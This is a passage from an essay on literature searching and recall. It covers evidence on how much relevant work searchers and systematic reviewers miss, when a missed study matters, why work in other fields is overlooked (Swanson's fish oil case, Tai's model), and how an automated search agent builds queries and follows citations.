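The lawyers in Blair and Maron's study believed that each search had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but at most one of the 40 searches had. The worst search found at most 2.8% of them, yet its results would have looked perfect to someone reading them because every document it retrieved was relevant.

The lawyers judged the documents carefully. When Blair and Maron gave them some of the same documents again without telling them, their judgments were almost perfectly consistent. But recognizing a relevant document is much easier than remembering which of 350,000 pages the search should have found. Having a lawyer do the searching did not clearly help. On five requests, a lawyer at the terminal averaged 15.2% recall and the paralegal 10.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Salton (1986), a computer scientist who worked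 on text retrieval, considered the search program typical of the automatic systems then in use.

Part of the explanation is what people do when a query returns too much. The usual remedy is to require another word, which makes the list short enough to read but excludes relevant papers that don't use that word. In Blair and Maron's illustration, a searcher has a 60% chance of thinking of a certain word, and a relevant document has a 70% chance of containing it. The chance of finding the document this way is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. For a second word, the figures are 50% and 60%. If the query requires both words, the chance falls to

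0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.126, or about 13%.

With five required words and a 70% chance at every step, the chance of retrieving a relevant document is below 3%. These calculations treat the words as independent, which probably exaggerates the fall, since related words tend to appear in the same documents. But the searcher sees only that the results have become more manageable and usually more relevant.

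People might stop searching later if they could see their recall, the share of relevant documents they have found. Hoenkamp and Van Vugt (2001) tested this in *The Influence of Recall Feedback in Information Retrieval on User Satisfaction* with 32 volunteers and an imitation search engine. The engine displayed some results with a pie chart of recall, using figures the researchers had made up.

When a task called for all the relevant documents and the results seemed to meet the need, volunteers were more satisfied if the chart showed high recall. But the charts had no detectable effect on whether people wanted to continue. That depended on whether the results met their need. When they did, 29% wanted to continue, compared with 84% when they didn't. People were much more willing to stop when one document was enough (93%) than when they had been asked to find everything (about 55%), even when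 the results were meant to be sufficient.

The volunteers had no personal stake in the answers, and they only said whether they would continue. A researcher who could lose a grant over a missed paper might take a low recall estimate more seriously. Still, the experiment suggests that understanding an estimate may not be enough to change people's behavior.

Dostert and Kelly (2009), in *Users' stopping behaviors and estimates of recall*, studied both when people stop searching and how much they think they have found. Maxwell (2020), reviewing research on stopping, cites their study as support for the view that people stop when what they have found "feels 'good enough'".

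### What people read first

The order of search results can affect which papers a researcher considers. In *Understanding PubMed user search behavior through log analysis*, Islamaj Dogan, Murray and colleagues (2009) examined a month of activity on PubMed, the main search engine for biomedical papers. Roughly four in five clicks were on the first page of results. PubMed then listed the newest papers first by default. People may have clicked on those papers because they were at the top, because they wanted recent work, or because the search had returned only one page, so the logs can't establish how much the position itself mattered.

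*Positional effects on citation and readership in arXiv* (Haque and Ginsparg, 2009) came closer to separating these explanations. arXiv, where physicists and astronomers share papers, announces new ones every day in the order they were submitted. Astrophysics papers at the top of the day's list had a median citation count 83% higher than papers further down. This order was not random either, because authors can aim for the top by submitting just after the daily deadline, and those who do may have better papers or promote them harder. Haque and Ginsparg therefore looked separately at papers that seemed to have reached the top by accident, and found an advantage of 44%. That is a better estimate of the effect of position, but it depends on having correctly identified which authors were aiming for the top.

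The best causal evidence comes from economics. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organization, emails a weekly list of its new working papers. *It's Good to Be First* (Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues, 2017) found that the order of the list was effectively random, so papers at the top were no better on average than the rest. They were still about 30% more likely to be viewed, downloaded and later cited. The researchers think busy readers skim the first few titles.

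Those extra citations also affect later searches. A researcher following citations will come across the first-listed paper more often than an equally good one from the middle of the same email, and may take seeing it repeatedly as a sign that the search is nearly complete.

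## How much relevant work is missed, and when it matters

A researcher can miss a relevant paper in three ways. The search may not retrieve it, perhaps because it is in a database the researcher didn't search or uses words the researcher didn't try. The search may retrieve it on the ninth page of results, which the researcher doesn't read. Or the researcher may read the title and abstract and wrongly reject it. Someone who stops early will leave papers unretrieved and unread. Wrong rejections are mistakes of judgment, so retrieving more records doesn't correct them unless the rejected paper comes up again.

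The best measurements of all three come from medicine, where systematic reviewers record what they searched and list the studies they accepted.

### How few earlier trials researchers cite

In *A systematic examination of the citation of prior research*, Robinson and Goodman (2011) examined 1,523 trials published between 1963 and 2004. They took the trials from 227 meta-analyses, which pool the results of several studies into one estimate. The trials in each meta-analysis tested the same treatment, so the later reports could have cited the earlier ones. The median report cited 21% of the trials that were more than a year older than it. The cited trials contained about 24% of the participants in those earlier trials, so authors weren't simply leaving out the small ones.

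Reports cited a median of two earlier trials, regardless of how many they could have cited. Of the 1,101 reports that could have cited at least five, 23% cited none and another 23% cited only one. This is roughly what one would expect if authors stopped at a couple of suitable references, like the students who stopped at the number of sources their assignment required.

But citations are a poor measure of searching. An author may read ten trials and cite two to save space. Authors can also cite a systematic review instead of the trials it covers. Robinson and Goodman couldn't tell why authors had left trials out, and noted that uncited trials may still have influenced a new trial's design. *Trends of Randomized Clinical Trials Citing Prior Systematic Reviews, 2007-2021* examined 4,003 trial reports and found that the share citing a systematic review rose from 35.5% in 2007–2008 to 71.8% since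 2020. The older figures therefore probably exaggerate how much earlier work trial authors neglect today, although more than a quarter of recent reports still cited no systematic review.

### What systematic reviewers fail to retrieve

How much systematic reviewers miss is a better guide to what a determined search can achieve. Bramer, Rethlefsen and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal database combinations for literature searches in systematic reviews*, studied 58 published reviews from a medical center in Rotterdam. Bramer, an information specialist there, had run the searches and kept all the results, so the team could check which databases had supplied the studies each review included.

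The main databases were MEDLINE, which makes up most of PubMed; Embase, a subscription database of biomedical research; Web of Science, which covers science more broadly; and Google Scholar.

| Databases searched | Recall, all reviews together | Recall in the worst review | Records to screen per included study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Scholar | 34% | 8% | 17 |
| MEDLINE | 79% | 50% | 41 |
| Embase | 86% | 46% | 57 |
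| Embase and MEDLINE | 93% | 67% | 62 |
| Embase, MEDLINE and Google Scholar | 96% | 79% | 64 |
| All four | 98% | 79% | 73 |

These recall figures are too high because they count only studies that at least one database search found. The reviews included another 84 studies from other sources. With those included, the four databases together found about 94% of the known studies.

Google Scholar's figure may be low partly because Bramer usually kept only the first 200 results, and sometimes only 100. Even so, those results contained 37 included studies that no other database search had found. Google Scholar searches the full text of articles, so it can find a paper whose title and abstract don't mention the topic.

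A search can also miss a paper that is in the database. One review of meditation and relaxation therapy included a study from a nursing journal. MEDLINE and Embase both had a record of the study, but only the Web of Science search found it, because of keywords that Web of Science had added.

Bramer and colleagues checked which databases 200 recent systematic reviews had searched. Almost all had used MEDLINE, but only 61% had used Embase, 35% Web of Science and 10% Google Scholar. The researchers estimated that 60% of the reviews had missed more than 5% of the relevant studies because of the databases they left out, and that only 23% had found them all. The estimate assumes that every reviewer searches as well as an experienced specialist, so the true losses may be larger. It also relies on one searcher's work at one hospital, and the best combination of databases may differ elsewhere.

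The last few studies take a lot of work to find. Adding Web of Science to the other three databases produced 18,923 more records and 42 more included studies, or about 450 records for each extra study. *Comparison of a traditional systematic review approach with review-of-reviews and semi-automation* (Reddy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) allows 30 seconds for an experienced reviewer to screen an abstract. At that speed, two people screening every record would spend a combined seven and a half hours or so for each extra study.

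### What screeners wrongly reject

In *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* (2020), Gartlehner and colleagues randomly assigned 280 people to screen abstracts on either a drug treatment or a public health topic, using the decisions in two published reviews as the correct answers. A single screener missed 13% of the relevant studies, and two screeners together missed 3%. Pairs also kept more of the irrelevant abstracts, 31% compared with 21% for one person.

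If two screeners made their mistakes independently, together they would miss about 2% of relevant studies (0.13 × 0.13), which is close to what the pairs missed. A second screener helps much less when the title and abstract are uninformative. Affengruber, Dobrescu and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening*, describe an orthopedic review in which pairs of screeners rejected 11 of the 134 eligible publications for this reason. The reviewers recovered all 11 by checking the reference lists of studies they had accepted. Language can cause similar mistakes. In a review of fibromyalgia treatments, English-speaking reviewers wrongly rejected 6 of 53 eligible articles in other languages, even though they had the full texts.

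How much a reviewer misses also depends on experience. Waffenschmidt, Knelangen and colleagues (2019), in *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews*, collected 23 screenings by nine people working alone. Experienced reviewers missed a median of 3% of relevant studies and less experienced ones 13%. In the worst case, a reviewer missed 11 of 19 relevant studies.

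For seven of these screenings, researchers recalculated the meta-analysis without the missed studies. The findings changed substantially in three, all screened by the same less experienced reviewer, who missed 58%, 19% and 17% of the studies. In the other four, experienced reviewers missed 0% to 11%, which had little or no effect on the findings. Seven screenings are too few to establish what share of studies can safely be missed, but in one review, losing 3 of 18 studies changed the result.

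### How long a full review takes

A systematic review usually takes more than a year. *Analysis of the time and workers needed to conduct systematic reviews* (2017) estimated an average of 67.3 weeks to complete and publish one, based on 195 completed reviews from PROSPERO, a register of planned systematic reviews. Reviewers of animal studies expected to need a median of 6.8 months but took 11.5 to submit their manuscript and 16.2 to see it published, according to *How long does it take to complete and publish a systematic review*. Reviews for Cochrane, an international organization known for its strict methods, take even longer, with a median of 2.4 years from protocol to publication according to *Study-based registers reduce waste in systematic reviewing*.

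Searching and screening take up only part of that time, because reviewers also have to extract data, assess the quality of each study and write the report. Using a single screener cuts screening time by about 60%, according to Affengruber and colleagues. Reviews also miss studies that appear between the search and publication, unless someone repeats the search. In 2013, the median gap was eight months.

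Even Cochrane reviews can miss studies. *Validation of the global resource of eczema trials (GREAT database)* (Nankervis, Devine and colleagues, 2015) compared a specialized database of eczema trials with 11 systematic reviews. It found three trials that seemed to belong in a Cochrane review of treatments against staphylococcus bacteria but were missing from it. The reviewers may have had a good reason to leave them out, but they didn't list the trials among the excluded studies.

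### Three cases where people came to harm

In June 2001, Ellen Roche, a healthy volunteer, died after inhaling the drug hexamethonium in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University. The federal Office for Human Research Protections (2001) found that the investigators and the ethics board had failed to obtain published literature linking hexamethonium to lung damage. Routine searches of MEDLINE and the internet would have turned up this literature, as would recent textbooks on lung disease.

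According to *Two deaths and two lessons*, an article on research ethics, the study protocol cited four reports in which 20 patients had inhaled hexamethonium without ill effects. That is weak evidence of safety, because even if the drug harmed one person in ten, all 20 patients would be unharmed about 12% of the time. The university's investigators later found reports of lung damage dating from 1953 to 1962. The lead researcher had searched PubMed, which didn't then cover the 1950s.

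A longer search, even one that wasn't exhaustive, would very probably have found the danger. One textbook might have been enough. But no literature search could have found all the evidence. California Healthline's *UCSF 1978 Study Didn't Report Outcomes* explains that the lead researcher had relied mainly on a 1978 study from the University of California, San Francisco, as evidence that the drug was safe to inhale. Two volunteers in that study had become ill, one seriously, and its researchers hadn't reported the illnesses.

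The Johns Hopkins team also had a warning from its own study. The first volunteer to inhale hexamethonium had a cough, shortness of breath and reduced lung function for eight days. The investigators gave the drug to others before those symptoms cleared and before telling the ethics board. Roche was the third person to receive it.

The other two cases involve unnecessary trials. Surgeons used the drug aprotinin to reduce bleeding during heart operations. In 2005, Fergusson and colleagues combined the results of aprotinin trials in the order they had appeared. They found that researchers had kept comparing the drug with a placebo or no treatment for years after the combined results showed that it reduced the need for blood transfusions. Patients in the comparison groups went without a treatment that the evidence already favored. The later reports cited few of the earlier trials. An exhaustive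 search wasn't needed, because an ordinary search of the medical literature would have found enough of them to answer the question. We can't tell from the citations whether the later researchers never looked for the earlier trials or found them and disregarded them.

Streptokinase dissolves blood clots, and doctors give it after heart attacks. In 1992, Lau and colleagues combined the results of its trials, adding one trial at a time in order of publication. They found that the combined results had already shown that it saved lives years before very large trials convinced most doctors. Many of the early trials were too small to be convincing on their own, and some seemed to contradict each other, so a doctor could have read several and reasonably remained unsure. A longer search alone would probably have changed little, because the main failure was in combining the evidence already known.

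Hexamethonium is therefore the only one of the three cases that clearly shows the danger of stopping a search too soon. Even in that case, the investigators could have prevented the death by responding properly to the first volunteer's symptoms.

### When a shorter search gives the same answer

In *Abbreviated literature searches were viable alternatives to comprehensive searches*, Nussbaumer-Streit, Klerings and colleagues (2018) tested how often a less thorough search changes a review's conclusions. They repeated the searches from 60 Cochrane reviews in 14 shortened forms, using one, two or three databases, with or without reference lists. When a shortened search missed studies, the team recalculated the results without them and asked the Cochrane authors whether their conclusions would change.

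Searching Embase alone changed the conclusion in 27% of reviews, compared with 8% when the search covered all three databases and the reference lists. In many of these cases, the authors would have drawn the same conclusion with less certainty. Opposite conclusions were rare, occurring in about 2% of reviews when the search combined two databases, or one database with reference lists.

The researchers had decided in advance to accept a shortened search if it changed the conclusions of no more than 10% of reviews. With only 60 reviews, the true rate for the best method could have been as high as 18%, so they couldn't show that any shortened search preserved certainty well enough. The rate of opposite conclusions could have been as high as 9%, which was within their standard. They recommend comprehensive searches when a decision requires high certainty and consider some shorter searches acceptable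 for other decisions.

Ewald, Klerings and colleagues (2020), in *Abbreviated and comprehensive literature searches*, measured how much shortened searches changed the estimates in 47 of the same reviews. They used one meta-analysis from each, with a median of six trials. With most of the shortened searches, half of the estimates didn't change. Even with the worst search, three-quarters changed by a factor of no more than 1.07. The errors didn't consistently favor the treatment or count against it.

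Depending on the search, 6–13% of the meta-analyses either gave an estimate in the opposite direction or no longer had enough data for one. None of the reversed estimates was statistically significant, so a careful reader wouldn't have taken them as proof of the opposite effect. However, only 13 of the 47 original estimates were statistically significant, so there were few clear findings to lose.

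A little arithmetic shows why averages are so stable. Let m be the share of the total weight that belongs to the missing trials, F the average effect in the trials found, and U the average effect in those missed. The average over all the trials is (1 − m)F + mU, so the error from using only the ones found is

F − [(1 − m)F + mU] = m(F − U).

The error is large only if the missing trials carry a lot of weight and give different results. Suppose they carry 20% of the weight, and the treatment prevents 6 deaths per 100 patients in the trials found but 4 in those missed. The reviewer will report 6 when the full average is 5.6. If the search misses trials at random, the found and missed trials will have about the same average result, and the main loss is precision. If the trials are of similar size and a fraction m of them is missing, the margin of error grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − m), or about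 12% when a fifth are missing. In Ewald and colleagues' data, the standard errors grew by only 2–6% on average.

Searches don't miss trials at random, and the ones they miss can matter less to a review's result. When Ewald and colleagues searched only MEDLINE, the trials they missed had a median of 100 participants, compared with 135 for those they found. Smaller trials usually carry less weight in a meta-analysis's average.

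In 2003, Egger and colleagues compared hard-to-find trials with easy-to-find ones and concluded that the hard-to-find trials were often of lower quality. Including them can therefore make a review less accurate, and Egger and colleagues suggested that reviewers with limited time might do better to assess trial quality carefully than to search more widely. This is a strong argument against treating high recall as good in itself. But reviewers have to find a trial before they can judge its quality, and they can then exclude a poor one or give it less weight.

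Veginadu, Calache and colleagues (2022), in *An overview of methodological approaches in systematic reviews*, summarize more recent evidence on leaving out non-English and unpublished studies. Reviews of conventional medicine restricted to English-language studies showed no systematic bias, and leaving out unpublished trials had little or no effect on average results. However, one of the reviews they cover found that published trials tend to report larger benefits than trials in reports, conference abstracts and other "gray literature", so leaving out gray literature could exaggerate how well a treatment works. Veginadu and colleagues describe all of this evidence as limited.

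These findings don't show that reading the first page of results is good enough. Even for the shortest searches in the Cochrane studies, professional reviewers carefully constructed the queries and searched a whole database. Ewald and colleagues also compared the short searches with the original Cochrane searches, not with all existing evidence. If both missed the same unpublished trials, the comparison would show no loss. The studies were also of treatments, where each trial contributes a number to an average. According to *Defining the process to literature searching in systematic reviews*, it is less clear that reviews of qualitative research and public health need a comprehensive search, partly because it is harder to show what a missed study would have added.

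### When one missing paper changes the answer

Shortened searches are most dangerous when a few studies hold most of the evidence. The worst error in Ewald and colleagues' sample was in a meta-analysis of how many patients dropped out because of side effects. Two of its five trials came from the drug manufacturer's unpublished data, and together they carried 82.5% of the weight. Every shortened search missed them. The estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.8 with most searches and 2.4 with the worst. In the formula above, m is 0.825, so almost all of the difference between the missing trials and the others becomes error.

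A single trial often has too few patients to reveal a rare harm. Suppose a drug seriously harms one patient in 1,000. If 100 patients take it in a trial, the chance of seeing at least one case is less than 10%. The median meta-analysis in Ewald and colleagues' sample had 1,371 participants in total. If half of them took the drug, a reviewer would expect fewer than one case in all the trials combined. A review of those trials could therefore estimate the benefit correctly but provide no useful evidence about the harm.

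Search shortcuts can miss evidence on harms, which often comes from studies other than trials. When Reddy and colleagues updated a review of treatments for early-stage prostate cancer, they tried taking studies from earlier systematic reviews instead of relying on a new database search. This saved about 25 hours of screening but found only 33 of the 59 eligible publications. The earlier reviews had concentrated on trials. Sixteen of the missed studies were cohort studies, which follow groups of patients over time, and three-quarters of those looked at harms, including effects on quality of life. Side effects such as incontinence matter a great deal to these patients, but a doctor relying on this shortcut would have had much better evidence about the treatments' benefits than about their harms.

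A single trial can matter for harms even when it makes no difference to the average benefit. Five reviews included trials that were missing from the eczema database. For four of them, Nankervis and colleagues thought it very unlikely that leaving out the trials missing in error would have changed the conclusions. In the fifth, the conclusion about side effects might have been weaker without one trial.

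If a researcher claims that a method always fails, one convincing counterexample refutes the claim, however many failures there are. Suppose a search has an 80% chance of finding each relevant paper, independently of the others. If only one paper reports a success, the researcher has a 20% chance of missing it. If three papers do, the chance of missing all three is less than 1% (0.2³). In practice that chance may be higher, because papers that report the same unusual finding may use the same unfamiliar words, and a search that lacks those words could miss them all.

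A researcher who wants to write that no relevant paper exists can use the patent formula from the first section to calculate how strongly a failed search supports that claim. Suppose the researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that exactly one relevant paper exists, then searches and finds nothing. If the search had an 80% chance of finding the paper, there is still about a 17% chance that it exists. If the search had a 95% chance, this falls to about 5%. If the search had only a 20% chance, roughly the share of relevant documents that the lawyers in Blair and Maron's study found, it is about 44%.

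## Why relevant work in other fields escapes specialists

Searching for longer helps only if the search can reach the missing papers. Suppose 200 relevant papers exist, 120 in the researcher's own field and 80 in another field with its own terms and journals. Each day of searching with familiar terms finds half of the remaining papers in the home field and none in the other. The first day brings 60 papers, the second 30, and the fourth only 7 or 8. By then the researcher has about 112 papers, and so few new ones are turning up that stopping looks sensible. Recall is 56%, and more searching of the same kind can't raise it above 60%.

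### Different words for the same idea

People rarely choose the same word for the same thing. Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987), in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, studied the words people chose spontaneously in five areas related to computer use. In every area, the chance that two people favored the same term was below 20%. Brennan (1996), in *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog*, gives the range as 7% to 18%. To get rid of a file, people might try "remove", "delete", "erase", "kill" or "trash". Allowing 20 synonyms for one command raised the chance of a match only to about 80%.

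The same team had described some of its experiments four years earlier, in Bell System Technical Journal's *Human Factors and Behavioral Science* (1983). When people wrote instructions for a typist correcting a text, two of them used the same verb for the same correction only 8% of the time. Someone who met the same kind of correction twice repeated their verb only 34% of the time. A researcher could therefore miss a paper because it uses a word they might have searched for on another day.

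Expert cooks didn't choose more uniform key words than less skilled cooks. Researchers asked cooks to choose key words for 188 recipes and compared the first word each cook gave for a recipe. Eight cooking teachers used 303 different words, eight novices 252, and eight cooks of intermediate skill 220. The researchers speculated that experts have a large, specialized vocabulary.

These experiments probably exaggerate the problem for literature searches, since an abstract contains many words that might match and specialists agree on many technical terms. But experienced searchers also choose very different terms for the same question. *Human, Database, and Domain Factors in Content Indexing and Access* (Bates, 1996) cites a 1988 study by Saracevic and Kantor that made 800 comparisons between pairs of searchers. The search terms were identical in only 1.5% of the comparisons, and the overlap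 was a quarter or less in 56%.

Bates also tried four wordings of one question on the 1996 search engine AltaVista. One combined "freedom of speech" with "Internet", and another "First Amendment" with "Web". The four top-ten lists had no results in common. The test was informal and covered only one topic, and the lists might have overlapped further down, where few people look.

Trying more search terms helps a specialist less when the terms come mostly from one field. If each term had an independent 15% chance of finding a certain paper, five terms would give a 56% chance and ten would give 80%. But a specialist's terms aren't independent, because they mostly come from the same textbooks and journals, and all ten may miss a paper by engineers who use a different name, such as "air truck". In a passage quoted by the blogger Durusau, Furnas and colleagues report that long lists of alternative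 names, weighted by how likely people are to use them, can raise success rates three- to fivefold. To write such a list, a specialist would have to know the other field's words.

The same word can also mean different things. According to Brennan, in an application with 25 commands, two people who chose the same term meant the same command only 15% of the time. Specialists who search another field's database with their usual terms may therefore get pages of irrelevant results.

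### Two literatures that did not cite each other

Citation chasing can get around differences in vocabulary, because a reference connects two papers whatever words they use. It works only where some earlier author has made the connection, and authors tend to cite people they work with.

In 1986, Don Swanson, a physicist by training who worked at the University of Chicago's library school, published a medical hypothesis that he had assembled from other people's papers. One group of articles showed that dietary fish oil changes the blood, for example by making it less viscous. Another group suggested that similar changes might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold narrows the blood vessels of the fingers so sharply that the fingers turn white or blue. Together, the two groups implied that fish oil might help these patients, which nobody had proposed in print.

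Swanson later compared 25 articles from the fish oil group with 34 from the Raynaud's group and found that citations and other bibliographic clues did not reveal the connection between them. He called such unnoticed connections "undiscovered public knowledge". Anyone with access to a good library could have found both sets of articles, but few people had a reason to read both.

A Raynaud's specialist could have read every paper on the disease without coming across fish oil, so stopping too early was not the problem here. If "relevant" meant "about Raynaud's", that specialist's recall would have been 100%. The fish oil papers became relevant only once someone noticed that the same blood changes appeared in both literatures. A specialist following references from the Raynaud's papers would have had almost no chance of reaching them.

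Swanson's reasoning follows what researchers now call the A–B–C pattern. One set of papers links A with B, a separate set links B with C, and no paper links A with C. Here A is fish oil, B is the change in the blood, and C is Raynaud's. To look for such cases deliberately, a searcher can start with a disease, list the bodily changes that its literature mentions, and search for anything known to affect those changes. The searcher then removes any results that already appear in papers about the disease, and the rest are possible new treatments.

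*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports a trial of 32 patients by a team at Albany Medical College. Patients took 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, and the researchers timed how long they could withstand cold before blood flow in a finger stopped. In the fish oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. Patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs on its own, benefited, but those whose Raynaud's came with another disease did not.

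The researchers were able to bring on an attack in some of the primary patients at the start. Of these, 5 of the 11 on fish oil later resisted one, compared with 1 of the 9 on olive oil. The team reported a p-value of 0.05 for this difference. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small groups, gives about 0.16 for those counts, which is weaker evidence, but the team may have used a test that included more of the data.

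Swanson's *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989) presented the trial as support for his method but did not say whether the Albany team got the idea from him. If they hadn't, specialists were already making the connection without his help. A later summary, EBSCO's *Natural treatments for Raynaud's phenomenon*, still describes the evidence for supplements such as fish oil as preliminary. So Swanson had found a hypothesis worth testing, but the trial did not establish fish oil as a treatment.

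In his second well-known case, Swanson again connected two separate literatures, noticing that a lack of magnesium produces effects resembling those of migraine. No paper had made this connection. According to Elicit's *Looking for Hidden Gems in Scientific Literature* (2025), clinical trials later supported his suggestion that magnesium supplements could relieve migraine.

### Why the pattern produces so many false links

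Links from A to B and from B to C don't guarantee a link from A to C. The direction of each effect matters. If fish oil thickened the blood, the same chain would predict that it made Raynaud's worse, but a program that only counted which terms appear together could give the chain the same score. The size of each effect matters too, since A may change B too little to affect C. Some middle terms are also too general to be informative. Many drugs and many diseases appear in papers alongside "inflammation", so that word can connect almost any drug with almost any disease.

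The number of candidates also grows quickly. If the papers on a disease mention 50 bodily changes, and each change is linked to 200 substances, there are 10,000 chains to consider. Suppose 10 of them are real. A filter that keeps nine of those and rejects 99% of the rest will still pass about 100 false ones. Only about one in 12 of the chains that pass would be real, and finding out which might take a clinical trial for each.

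Researchers have had trouble measuring whether newer methods are better. For more than three decades, as Elicit describes, they mostly checked whether a program could rediscover Swanson's links and a few others. Those cases are too few to rank methods, and they cover a tiny part of medicine. Researchers can also give a program only papers published before a certain year and check whether the pairs of terms it predicts appear together in later papers. However, most pairs that appear together are trivial, such as "diabetes" and "blood sugar", so a program can score well without finding anything useful.

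Elicit concluded in October 2025 that discoveries made this way had rarely reached clinical trials or approved drugs, and that working scientists had used the methods relatively little. Because Elicit makes a literature search tool and has reason to favor these methods, its assessment is more persuasive than the same criticism from a rival would be.

### The wrong database and the wrong colleagues

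Databases are divided by discipline, so a good query can miss relevant work if the researcher runs it in the wrong one. Ogilvie, Hamilton and colleagues (2005), in *Systematic reviews of health effects of social interventions*, traced the sources of a review on persuading people to walk or cycle instead of driving. Only four of the 69 relevant studies were in a leading health database such as MEDLINE, while about half were in a specialized transport database. A health researcher who searched only MEDLINE would have missed nearly all of them, however many synonyms for "cycling" the query included.

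Asking colleagues can turn up work that a researcher's own databases lack, but how much it helps varies widely. *Searching and synthesising 'grey literature' and 'grey information' in public health* contrasts a review of walking and cycling, where emails to key informants added little, with a review of behavior-change programs, where informants supplied 70% of the included items. The second review covered only gray literature, so informants had much more to add. In one of the article's own case studies, requests sometimes passed through several people before reaching someone with useful information.

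The chain of acquaintances has to leave the field at some point, and Mary Tai's did not get far enough. In 1994, Tai, a nutrition researcher, proposed "Tai's model" in the journal *Diabetes Care*. It was a way to calculate the area under a curve, such as the one from a glucose tolerance test. In this test, a patient drinks a sugar solution and doctors measure the sugar in the blood at intervals. The area under the resulting curve summarizes how much the blood sugar rose and for how long. Tai proposed dividing this area into simple shapes and adding them up. If the readings y₀, y₁ and so on come at times t₀, t₁ and so on, the area is roughly the sum of

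(tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ)(yᵢ + yᵢ₊₁)/2

over all the intervals. With readings of 5, 8 and 6 at half-hour intervals, the two strips have areas of 30 × 6.5 and 30 × 7, or 405 in total. Mathematicians call this the trapezoidal rule. Students learn it in introductory calculus, and Babylonian astronomers were using it before 50 BCE.

Neither the reviewers nor the editors noticed that the method already existed. Tai later explained that she had worked it out in 1981 during a session with her statistical adviser. Colleagues at the Obesity Research Center were already using it under the name "Tai's formula" and asked her to publish it so that they could cite it. Tai, her colleagues, the reviewers and the editors all had the same gap in their knowledge, although each group's approval would have seemed like independent confirmation that the method was new.

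Several readers wrote to the journal to object that same year, so some people in diabetes research knew the rule. The people Tai had consulted either didn't know it or didn't recognize it. The paper had more than 500 citations by March 2025, though some cite it as a cautionary tale. The episode did little harm because the rule works. A researcher who unknowingly repeats a failed experiment from another field gains less from the effort.

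### How one team searched across thirteen fields

Greenhalgh and Peacock's 2005 paper, *Effectiveness and efficiency of search methods in systematic reviews of complex evidence*, describes how their team found sources for a deliberately cross-disciplinary review of how new ways of organizing services spread through health care. Six researchers mapped 13 research traditions, looked through more than 6,000 abstracts and book titles, and cited 495 sources.

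The searches planned in the protocol, which covered 15 databases and 32 journals, supplied only 30% of those sources. Citation chasing and similar "snowballing" supplied 51%, and personal knowledge or contacts 24%. The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some sources turned up in more than one way. Methods that looked more systematic often took longer for each useful source:

| Method | Total time | Time per useful source |
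|---|---|---|
| Finding later papers that cite selected ones | About a day | 15 minutes |
| Searching databases | About two weeks | 40 minutes |
| Going through journals by hand | A month | 9 hours |

Following references backwards produced the most sources, though the team couldn't time it separately because they did it while reading. Tracking later citations uncovered three systematic reviews that no other method had found. The team found five sources by chance, including a major systematic review that someone who didn't know about the project handed to one of the researchers in a coffee queue.

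These percentages suggest that citation chasing works well, although they don't measure recall. The team could follow references from papers in many different clusters because they had browsed libraries and bookshops to get a feel for the whole area and worked across all 13 traditions. Someone who starts with ten papers from one cluster may never reach the others this way.

### The case for staying in one's own field

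Most papers in distant fields are irrelevant to any given question, so ignoring them can be sensible. In reviews of medical treatments, where the relevant studies are mostly in medical databases, Greenhalgh and Peacock cite evidence that searching 26 databases beyond the four standard ones added only 2.4% more trials. The screening rule also supports ignoring distant fields in many cases. Under this rule, a record is worth a look if its chance of being relevant exceeds c/v, the time needed to screen it divided by the value of a relevant paper. If one record in 5,000 from a distant field is relevant and each takes a minute to screen, the search is worthwhile only if a relevant paper is worth more than 83 hours of work. A paper describing a new treatment might be worth that much, but one more trial that agrees with the last nine is worth far less.

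The number of possible connections between fields also gives researchers a reason to specialize. A thousand specialties make 499,500 pairs. Swanson thought that "innumerable pairs" of unconnected literatures were logically related, but even if one pair in a hundred were, a specialist who picked a second field at random would almost always pick an unrelated one.

It may be reasonable for each specialist to search only their own field, but the field as a whole can still miss work it needs. Suppose ten specialists each have an independent 50% chance of noticing an important paper in their own literature. The chance that all ten miss it is about one in 1,000, and anyone who notices it can tell the others. If the paper is in another field and each of the ten sensibly decides not to search there, all ten will miss it, and none of them will be able to tell the others about it.

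The calculation also assumes that specialists can find relevant work in a distant field only by screening its papers one by one. Greenhalgh and Peacock's team got nearly a quarter of their sources from what they and their contacts already knew, which took little time. Tai didn't need to search the mathematical literature, because almost anyone who taught calculus could have named the rule. When specialists know which field is relevant, a short conversation with someone in it can be worthwhile even if a search isn't. But a Raynaud's specialist in 1985 would have had no particular reason to call someone who studied fish oil.

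## How an automated search covers a literature

A search agent is a language model that writes its own queries, reads the results and decides what to do next. Unlike the Raynaud's specialist, it doesn't need a particular reason to look in another field, because it can try that field's vocabulary in seconds. It can still only find papers that some query or citation leads to, in databases it can access.

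### One question, step by step

The example in this section uses the question behind the last section's transport review: what persuades people to walk or cycle instead of driving? *AstaBench* (2025) describes how Asta Paper Finder, a program from the Allen Institute for AI, handles questions like this. Its engineers fixed the order of the steps in ordinary code, which calls a language model at certain points. They found this more efficient and reliable than letting the model run the whole search. The steps below are the program's, but the queries and papers are invented.

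The model first separates the subject of the question from other conditions, such as a date range. It then splits the subject into criteria and gives each one a weight. Here, a paper should test a way of changing how people travel, and it should measure walking, cycling or driving.

Next, the model rewrites the question in several ways. One version might mention "active commuting", another "reducing car use", and another "modal shift", a transport planners' term that a health researcher may not know. The program sends the original question and the rewrites to a search engine that returns passages, and it groups the passages by paper. Sometimes a passage describes another paper, as in "Smith found that cycling lessons reduced car trips". The program also adds Smith's paper to the candidates, with that passage as evidence. This can find a paper whose full text isn't searchable.

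The model grades each candidate paper it reads on every criterion and combines the grades into an overall level of relevance. The program treats the queries as competing sources of relevant papers when it decides which query's results to grade next. This decision is much like the forager's problem of dividing its time between patches.

The program then follows citations in both directions from the better papers, and the model grades the results. Twenty good papers with 40 references each could add 800 candidates. *SurveyAgent-HKA* (2026), which describes a program that writes literature surveys, adds only papers that at least two of the retrieved papers cite.

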